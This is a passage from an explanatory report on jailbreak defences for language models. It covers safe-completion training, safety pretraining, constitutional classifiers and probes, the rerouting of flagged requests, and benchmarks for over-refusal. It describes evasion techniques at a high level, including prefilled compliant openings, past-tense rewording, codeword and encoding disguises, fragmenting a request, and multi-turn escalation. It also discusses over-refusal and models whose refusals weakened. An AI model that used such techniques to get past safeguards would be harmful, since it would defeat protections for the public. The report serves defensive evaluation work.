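### The controlled experiment and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but that comparison is less informative about the method because GPT-5 is more capable and had different training data.

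The test used about 9,000 anonymized safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each answer broke the relevant policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent and was somewhat prone to labeling dual-use prompts as malicious.

| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
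|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | slightly higher | higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher | higher |
| Malicious | similar | over 1 point higher | 10 points higher | much higher |

The safety gain on dual-use prompts best supports the method, because judging the request should work worst on those prompts. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

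The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, an answer that only educates the user about safety 2, and one that offers useful alternatives 3. A model that still refuses but adds an explanation and a suggestion therefore gains a point or two almost by definition. That may be an improvement for users, but it doesn't reduce over-refusal. The small gains on benign prompts are more relevant to that.

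A reasoning model graded each answer's harmfulness on a four-level scale, this time without seeing the policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. Serious failures also made up a smaller share of all its answers, so the shift was not merely the result of adding many trivial violations.

The effect was clearest on a separate set of 620 biology prompts, which included both requests where a full answer could be dangerous and harmless requests that looked similar. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

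OpenAI's policies shaped both the training and the automatic safety judgements, so a model could score well by learning the company's rules without other people finding it safer. As a check, human reviewers who did not see the policies compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers for each pair.

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
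|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version than for the refusal version, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models' answers for their overall balance of safety and helpfulness.

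The controlled experiment replaced both the SFT examples and the RL reward at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring their separate effects would be useful because other developers could copy the three kinds of response in SFT without building new reward models.

### Why this may ease competing objectives

The earlier request for an equally long summary of every chapter forced the chatbot to either disobey the instruction or reveal the secret. With safe-completion training, it can summarize the last chapter at full length, describing the confrontation in the library but leaving out the name. That answer satisfies most of the instruction and all of the no-spoiler rule, so the two rewards no longer conflict.

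Rewarding safe answers may also weaken the pressure to continue fluently. A safe partial answer follows naturally from a willing-sounding opening, while a refusal does not. If an attacker gets the chatbot to begin "Of course, here is the summary", the chatbot can continue in that tone without revealing anything.

Rewarding safe answers may also help with mismatched generalization, because harmful requests can take many forms while the dangerous part of the answer often looks much the same. Rewording a request in the past tense got it past GPT-4o's refusals, but a grader would still see the same instructions in the answer. This advantage is smaller when the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer, as in the most successful encoding attacks on GPT-4 and Claude. The graders also run only during training, so once people are using the model, it has to detect without them that an answer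 is becoming too detailed.

All of this is inferred from how the reward works. Yuan and colleagues did not test either of their controlled models on a set of jailbreaks, which would have checked it directly.

### Partial answers can leak

Unlike a bare refusal, a partial answer might contain something harmful, and that risk lasts through the whole answer, whereas a model usually commits to a refusal in the first few words.

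Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured this kind of leakage. Their method, which involves no training, steers the model as it answers, first toward refusing and then increasingly toward offering an alternative. GPT-4o judged the answers to four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Answers offering an alternative | Share of those that were unsafe | Unsafe alternatives among all answers |
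|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 24.5% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 74.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 89.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered | 90.3% | 8.0% | 7.2% |

In Llama, the steering tripled the share of answers that offered an alternative and doubled the chance that an alternative was unsafe, so unsafe alternatives became about six times as common. Safe alternatives rose from 22.4% to 61.1% of all answers, a large gain for users. When Kwon and colleagues removed the initial push toward refusal, the unsafe share of alternatives rose further, to 24.9%, so declining clearly before offering help seems to make the help safer.

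A model can offer alternatives more often without producing more unsafe content. An earlier steering method, SafeSwitch, raised the share of Qwen's answers that offered an alternative to 94.0% and lowered the unsafe share to 3.7%, although it also made Qwen refuse far more harmless prompts on XSTest. Safe-completion training, unlike steering, penalizes unsafe content directly, so a model trained this way may well produce less of it than these figures suggest.

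Leakage can also build up over several answers. The chatbot might tell a reader in one answer that the murderer is left-handed, in another that the murderer is not a member of the family, and in a third that the gardener is innocent. Each answer could pass as a harmless hint, but together they might leave only one suspect. Yuan and colleagues note that jailbreaks on dual-use topics often begin with a general discussion and move step by step toward specifics. A grader that scores one answer at a time will catch this only if it considers what the user has already learned.

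### The grader becomes the weak point

Suppose the safety grader misses that the full analysis in the student's example identifies the murderer, and gives it 0.9 instead of 0.1. The reward for that answer rises from 0.10 to 0.86, the highest of the four, and training pushes the chatbot to reveal the name. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores doesn't protect against this error, because only helpfulness distinguishes answers that all have high safety scores.

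Refusal training also depends on a grader, but the grader's task is easier in one respect, because someone who isn't a biologist can usually tell that a question concerns dangerous biology. Rewarding safe answers requires the grader to decide whether a particular paragraph makes harm materially easier. To do that, the grader needs to know which details are correct, which are hard to find elsewhere and which would most help someone trying to cause harm. This is a more demanding form of the parity problem, since the grader must understand an answer's consequences as well as its language.

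The helpfulness grader could also reward the wrong behavior. If it gives credit for any plausible list of alternatives, a model could learn to end every refusal with an unhelpful list. The human reviewers preferred the safe-completion models, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in 2025.

### Jailbreak and over-refusal results in 2026

OpenAI has kept the general approach. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, used largely the same safety methods as GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure, which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. According to its training section, the models learn to reason through RL, and reasoning helps them follow safety policies. The card gives no reward formula, so OpenAI may have changed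 the multiplied reward it used in 2025.

On prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled more harmful requests safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, refused fewer harmless ones and added fewer unnecessary caveats.

OpenAI attributes the model's resistance to jailbreaks to adversarial training on attacks that other models generate. The tests below ran on the model alone, without the separate classifiers that protect it in ordinary use.

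The first test is a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of them came from an attacker model that was not used to generate training data, which makes this a better test of generalization than most. OpenAI says Astra had a high rate of refusing unsafe help. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of its cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. However, the attackers wrote the prompts in the fixed set to defeat earlier models, so any new model has an advantage on them. That advantage could be considerable if Astra comes from a new pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained models have different weaknesses.

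The second test is harder to pass by luck. Attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in $n$ attempts. If each attempt failed independently 91.5% of the time, the model would pass a ten-attempt test with probability $0.915^{10}$, or about 41%. At 59%, it would pass about one time in 200. Real attempts are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why a refusal rate that sounds high can still be poor protection against a persistent attacker. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

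OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more often for users the company's systems have flagged as possibly high-risk. This varies the balance of objectives by user, while most of the reward schemes in the previous sections vary it by type of prompt. The extra refusals are limited to a small group, though some of those users will be biologists or security researchers with honest reasons to ask.

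A version of the smaller GPT-6 Sol released in October shows similar progress. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the system card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the model's safety score was 0.980 on prompts about severe biological threats, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.971 on dual-use biology prompts, up from 0.945. It also resisted more of the conversational attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attackers had.

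These gains did not carry over automatically to the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from their system card that OpenAI noticed both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and changed where they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz adds that this only partly fixed the problem.

SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing biological catastrophes, found a similar weakness when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the separate biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this version rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every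 one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the classifiers were probably making up for a gap in the model's own training.

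## Acting outside fine-tuning: pretraining and separate classifiers

Developers who doubt that fine-tuning is enough can add separate classifiers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, or change the model's pretraining text.

### Rewriting the pretraining data

Wei and colleagues suggested building values in from pretraining, which could ease the pressure on a model to continue harmful text fluently. If harmful text in the pretraining data usually led into an explanation of the danger or a refusal, fluent continuation and safety would no longer conflict.

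In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the team used the higher score because it cared more about catching harmful text than avoiding false alarms. It left text that scored 0 unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that keep the facts and explain the risks. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and says why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles it calls moral education.

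In another version, the team labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning token at random places, so that the model learned to expect the token in such text. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the token.

Before fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model trained on the original data. After all the models received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included WildJailbreak and another public safety dataset, they handled harmful requests about equally well. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them again on GSM8K math problems.

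| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tokens and guided search | 8.4% | – |

Removing all the harmful data made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each kind of data they then added made the model safer. The final drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, depends partly on the guided search, which the developer has to run every time the model answers.

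When the team introduced the warning tokens only during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training. That model had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison also includes the effect of the rewritten text.

Average ability hardly changed, but the models were too small for this to show much. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and under 8% on GSM8K. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

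These attack success rates are for plainly worded requests, so they show that safety from pretraining survives later training better, not that it resists jailbreaks. Coverage is also a problem, because which text gets rewritten depends on the scoring models. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team tried as a scorer and rejected, gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure. A scorer can also miss harm in a language or format it handles poorly, and that text would enter pretraining unchanged.

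### When to introduce the safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but varied when the safety data was introduced. Three models switched from only harmless text to the mix with rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, and a fourth trained only on harmless text throughout.

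With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. The same two switching points gave the best resistance to optimized suffixes, which is more direct evidence about jailbreaks. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at 0% or 20% worked best. With the guided search, switching at 0% worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning token means.

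A later start also means less safety data in total, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. That makes the good result from starting at 60% more surprising, since that model saw less than half as much safety data as the one that started at 0%.

Starting early didn't reduce ability. Average scores were 37.2% for a start at 0% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score fell from 12.7% to 5.8%. A lack of facts found in text about sensitive subjects probably doesn't explain this drop, because Maini and colleagues found almost no loss on TriviaQA from training on harmless text alone (34.6%, against 35.2% for the original data). Models that started earlier also complied with more harmless requests.

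Both studies used the same small architecture, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier. Pretraining is also a slow way to respond to new jailbreaks, because a developer can't repeat it every time someone finds one.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A separate classifier is much easier to update. It scores the user's input, the model's output, or both for harm, and stops the exchange if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

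For the publisher's chatbot, the restricted list might include the murderer's identity and any set of hints that leaves only one suspect. The permitted list might include summaries of the early chapters and the history of detective fiction. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, place them in different settings, and apply known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The permitted list serves the same purpose as the harmless lookalikes in WildJailbreak, and Anthropic found the list essential for limiting over-refusal.

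This first system used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer token by token as the model wrote it, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no one got the prototype to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

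The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. This version had only automated tests, and the results from human attackers come from the prototype.

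### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier didn't detect it. They could also have the model disguise its answer. If a reader asks the chatbot to call each suspect by the name of a flower, a classifier that processes the answer without the question can't tell that "It was the tulip" refers to a suspect. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up codes like this, but the training evidently didn't cover enough of them.

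Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The size of the loss varies, so attackers may find disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the team had a small classifier check everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier only adds some computation, because the larger classifier makes the decision.

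The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a harm score from the internal activity of the model it protects. The model computes that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, although its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If the chatbot writes three harmless paragraphs and then names the murderer, the label "harmful" covers all of it. Ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect the harmless paragraphs too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token $t$ by

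$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is 1 in their experiments. If the score is −4 in the harmless paragraphs and 3 where the chatbot names the murderer, a token at the end counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the earlier text. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on whichever passage looks most suspicious, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

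The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
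| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also less certain because the designs protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through.

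Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design.

Over roughly 1,700 hours, no one found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Participants in the paid program also found no such attack on the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

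### A separate objective with the same gaps

A classifier is trained with its own loss, which doesn't reward helpfulness, following instructions or continuing text smoothly. Getting the chatbot to begin an answer with "Of course" makes it more likely to continue, but the classifier only has to label the result. The safety term in the weighted sum no longer shares parameters with the other terms. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness remains, but it now depends mostly on the classifier's threshold, which the developer can change quickly and without retraining.

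Mismatched generalization remains a problem for classifiers because they learn from examples, whose range is set by the constitution, translations and list of jailbreak techniques. All the tests above concern weapons, so they don't measure how well the classifiers block harassment or fraud. The flower code worked on the first design even though the chatbot correctly interpreted it, which is the failure of safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues warned about.

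The probe may help here because it reads the model's own representation of the text. If the model has decoded the text, the probe may be able to use the decoded meaning. But it still has to learn from examples which patterns of activity indicate harm, and those patterns may not carry over to encoded text.

### A guard that knows only familiar attacks

A much weaker guard shows what happens without parity. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a detector that needs no training. It holds 13,811 harmful English prompts, each converted by a multilingual embedding model into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector converts a new prompt in the same way and calculates

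$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^\top c$$

Here $f(x)$ is the new prompt's list of numbers, $C$ is the stored collection, and $s(x)$ is the similarity to the closest stored prompt. The detector blocks the prompt if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Ideally, a jailbreak in Arabic has a list of numbers close to that of its English equivalent.

This works for jailbreaks that follow well-known templates. On one set of these, with the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, the detector caught 91.9% of attacks in English and 78.5% to 87.7% of the same attacks translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On Aegis 2.0, a more varied collection of unsafe prompts, it caught only 3.3% in English and 4.5% to 6.4% in translation.

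The detector did no better in English, so language isn't the main cause of the failure. The embedding model can process all four languages, but the detector measures similarity to known attacks rather than harm, and many harmful requests resemble nothing in the collection. As with the graders in safe-completion training, being able to process the text isn't enough for parity.

Adding more stored attacks doesn't solve this. In a test on another set of templated attacks, using the whole collection instead of a quarter of it raised the share of English attacks caught from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 63.2% to 80.1%. Each new entry is another attack that a harmless prompt can match by mistake. Alanova and colleagues recommend the method only as a lightweight first filter.

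### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When a classifier raises a false alarm, a user with an honest question usually gets no answer. In June 2026, Anthropic reduced this problem with Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

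A short calculation shows why this permits a more cautious classifier. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of answering a harmful request, and $F$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If $H$ is 100 and an honest user loses 1 from a refusal, the developer should flag requests that are more than about 1% likely to be harmful. If the user instead gets an answer from a weaker model and loses only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. This assumes that the weaker model's answer to a harmful request can't do serious harm.

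Anthropic set the classifiers very cautiously. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions, and most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. The session rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts single requests and covers far fewer topics. Anthropic's help pages told users of Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 to expect frequent rerouting in cybersecurity and advised against using the models for professional biology research.

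Before release, paid outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic said at the launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

### The White House dispute over Fable 5

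That position met resistance within days. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

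The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

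Officials were not persuaded, according to 张's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Their position as of June 18 was that Anthropic had to fix the problem instead of arguing that the government exaggerated it, and had to keep searching all its frontier models for jailbreaks and report what it found. The National Security Agency had concluded that users could get around the safeguards. The report describes the government's position as a demand for "zero jailbreaks", which goes further than the conditions it lists, and cites independent security experts who doubt that anyone could meet it. They consider safeguards temporary and expect skilled users or future models to get past them eventually.

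The classifier results support the experts. Testers found at least one serious jailbreak in each Anthropic design, even when they worked only on weapons questions and for a limited time. A more realistic standard would set how much effort a jailbreak must take and how much harm it may allow.

The settlement was closer to that. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities, so the change may have done little for security unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop those requests.

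Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks of Fable 5 reach only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. In the draft, severity depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The government had no such agreed scale when it had to decide whether one jailbreak justified withdrawing a model.

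## What each remedy costs in helpfulness

Anthropic's classifiers made Fable 5 less useful for biology and security work, and the other remedies have drawbacks too. The table lists what each remedy changes, which failure it targets, what a developer needs for it, and what researchers found when they measured its effect on helpfulness.

| Remedy | What it changes | Failure targeted | What it needs | Measured cost |
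|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp's 44 languages | Range of safety data | Mismatched generalization | New data, and models to write and check it | Lower mathematics scores in all four instruction-tuned models, much more over-refusal in one |
| Encoded matched pairs | Range of safety data | Mismatched generalization | New data | No published test on a chat model |
| WildJailbreak's examples | Range of safety data | Both | New data, including harmless lookalikes | Little over-refusal with disguised harmless examples, severe without harmless examples |
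| Self-play | Safety data and reward | Both | An attacker and a reward model | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Safe RLHF's adjustable weight | Objective balance | Competing objectives | A reward model and a cost model | None in helpfulness, which rose |
| Beacon's rewards by prompt type | Objective balance | Competing objectives | A new reward and supplied safe answers | Slightly more over-refusal on Qwen3-8B |
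| Recovery examples and DOOR | Examples and loss within an answer | Competing objectives | Harmful openings that turn into refusals | Slightly lower general ability, and some over-refusal with weighted tokens |
| Safe completions | What counts as a good answer | Competing objectives | New reward models and written policies | None in helpfulness, which rose slightly on harmless prompts |
| Rewritten pretraining text | Pretraining data | Mainly competing objectives | A model to rewrite text, and a new pretraining run | Almost no loss of ability in very small models |
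| Anthropic's classifiers | Nothing in the model itself | Both | Another model or a probe | Some refusals of ordinary traffic, extra computing |

Most of these losses in helpfulness can't be compared directly, because the models, judges and benchmarks differ. Anthropic reports refusals as a share of ordinary traffic, while most of the other over-refusal rates come from requests chosen because they sound dangerous. If 1% of ordinary requests sound dangerous and a system refuses 5% of those and nothing else, it refuses 0.05% of all traffic. Two equally cautious systems could therefore have refusal rates of 0.05% and 5%, depending on which requests were counted.

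The measured loss of ability also depends on the test. After MSafeTemp training, Apertus-8B scored 61.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.6% before, but its mathematics score fell by 12 points. Testing only general knowledge would have missed that decline. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on both tests after training, with its MMLU score falling from 72.0% to 63.6%.

Across several of the experiments, over-refusal tends to stay low when training penalizes needless refusals or includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and it rises sharply when training consists mostly of refusals.

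### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest has 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse and 200 harmful requests that resemble them. *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words. One version of Llama 2 rejected questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as not meaningful, while another answered them readily.

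XSTest is now too easy for leading models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six leading models, where 1 is perfect. The same models' HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were at opposite ends of that range, but both scored 0.97 on XSTest.

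These XSTest scores also cover the harmful requests, so they aren't over-refusal rates. If all 450 prompts count equally, a score of 0.97 means about 13 mistakes. The model's over-refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, depending on how many were refusals. The test is still useful for the small models in most training experiments, because their over-refusal rates on it range from under 1% to over 60%.

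OR-Bench is a larger and harder set of requests meant to be harmless. Its main fault is that some may be harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of them as harmful, so by that standard a perfect model would refuse those requests.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 4.6% of OR-Bench prompts. If the judge is right, the model must have answered at least three-quarters of the harmful ones. After training it refused 24.8%, which could mean it refused every harmful prompt and 6% of the harmless ones, or no harmful prompts and 31% of the harmless ones. The judge may be too strict, though. It belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, which refuses many harmless requests.

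Their results also show how much two measures of over-refusal can differ for the same training. The harmless HarmBench requests in the table are matched benign pairs in many languages.

| Refusals before and after MSafeTemp training | Harmless HarmBench requests | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% |
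| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% |

The Apertus models improved on both tests. Olmo's over-refusal rose sevenfold on one test but fell slightly on OR-Bench, probably because OR-Bench is in English and the increase came from other languages. Llama showed a large increase only on OR-Bench. Matched pairs are also flawed, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. A developer should probably use at least two of these tests and read a sample of the refused prompts.

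### Combining safety and helpfulness in one score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) to measure how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, draw on public tests. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques.

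The original *FORTRESS* has 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write the prompts and gave each one its own scoring checklist, because they thought existing tests of safeguards were not objective or robust enough.

The Safety Index is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If $R$ is the refusal rate, $C$ the compliance rate and $w$ the weight on refusals, a simple version is

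$$S = wR + (1-w)C$$

The choice of $w$ can reverse a ranking, as these two invented models show.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score, $w$ = 0.5 | Score, $w$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| Obliging | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.3 |

The cautious model does better whenever $w$ is above 15/23, or about 65%. Suppose both models receive 100,000 requests that sound dangerous, of which 1,000 are harmful. The cautious model stops 80 more harmful answers than the obliging one and refuses 14,850 more harmless requests. That could be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone build a biological weapon, but a terrible one if they would do only trivial harm.

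A weighted mean also gives some credit for refusing everything. With $w$ = 0.75, a program that never answers scores 75, while a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones scores only 73.8. A weighted harmonic mean would avoid this, because it is zero whenever either rate is zero.

Artificial Analysis says it emphasises refusals because the harms it covers are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and those that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. These exclusions make the labels less disputable, but the index therefore covers few of the dual-use requests where refusals hurt honest users most.

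The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But it gives closed models an advantage if their services include classifiers, so a difference in score may come from the classifiers rather than the models' training.

Averaging several tests can also hide a serious weakness. In the scores the Future of Life Institute lists, Grok 4 scores 0.40 on HarmBench but averages 0.84 over five tests because it scores at least 0.92 on the other four.

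### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, prove that, under certain conditions, no model can completely remove one kind of weakness and also keep its intended behaviour on harmless prompts. (This is a different team from the one that developed Beacon.)

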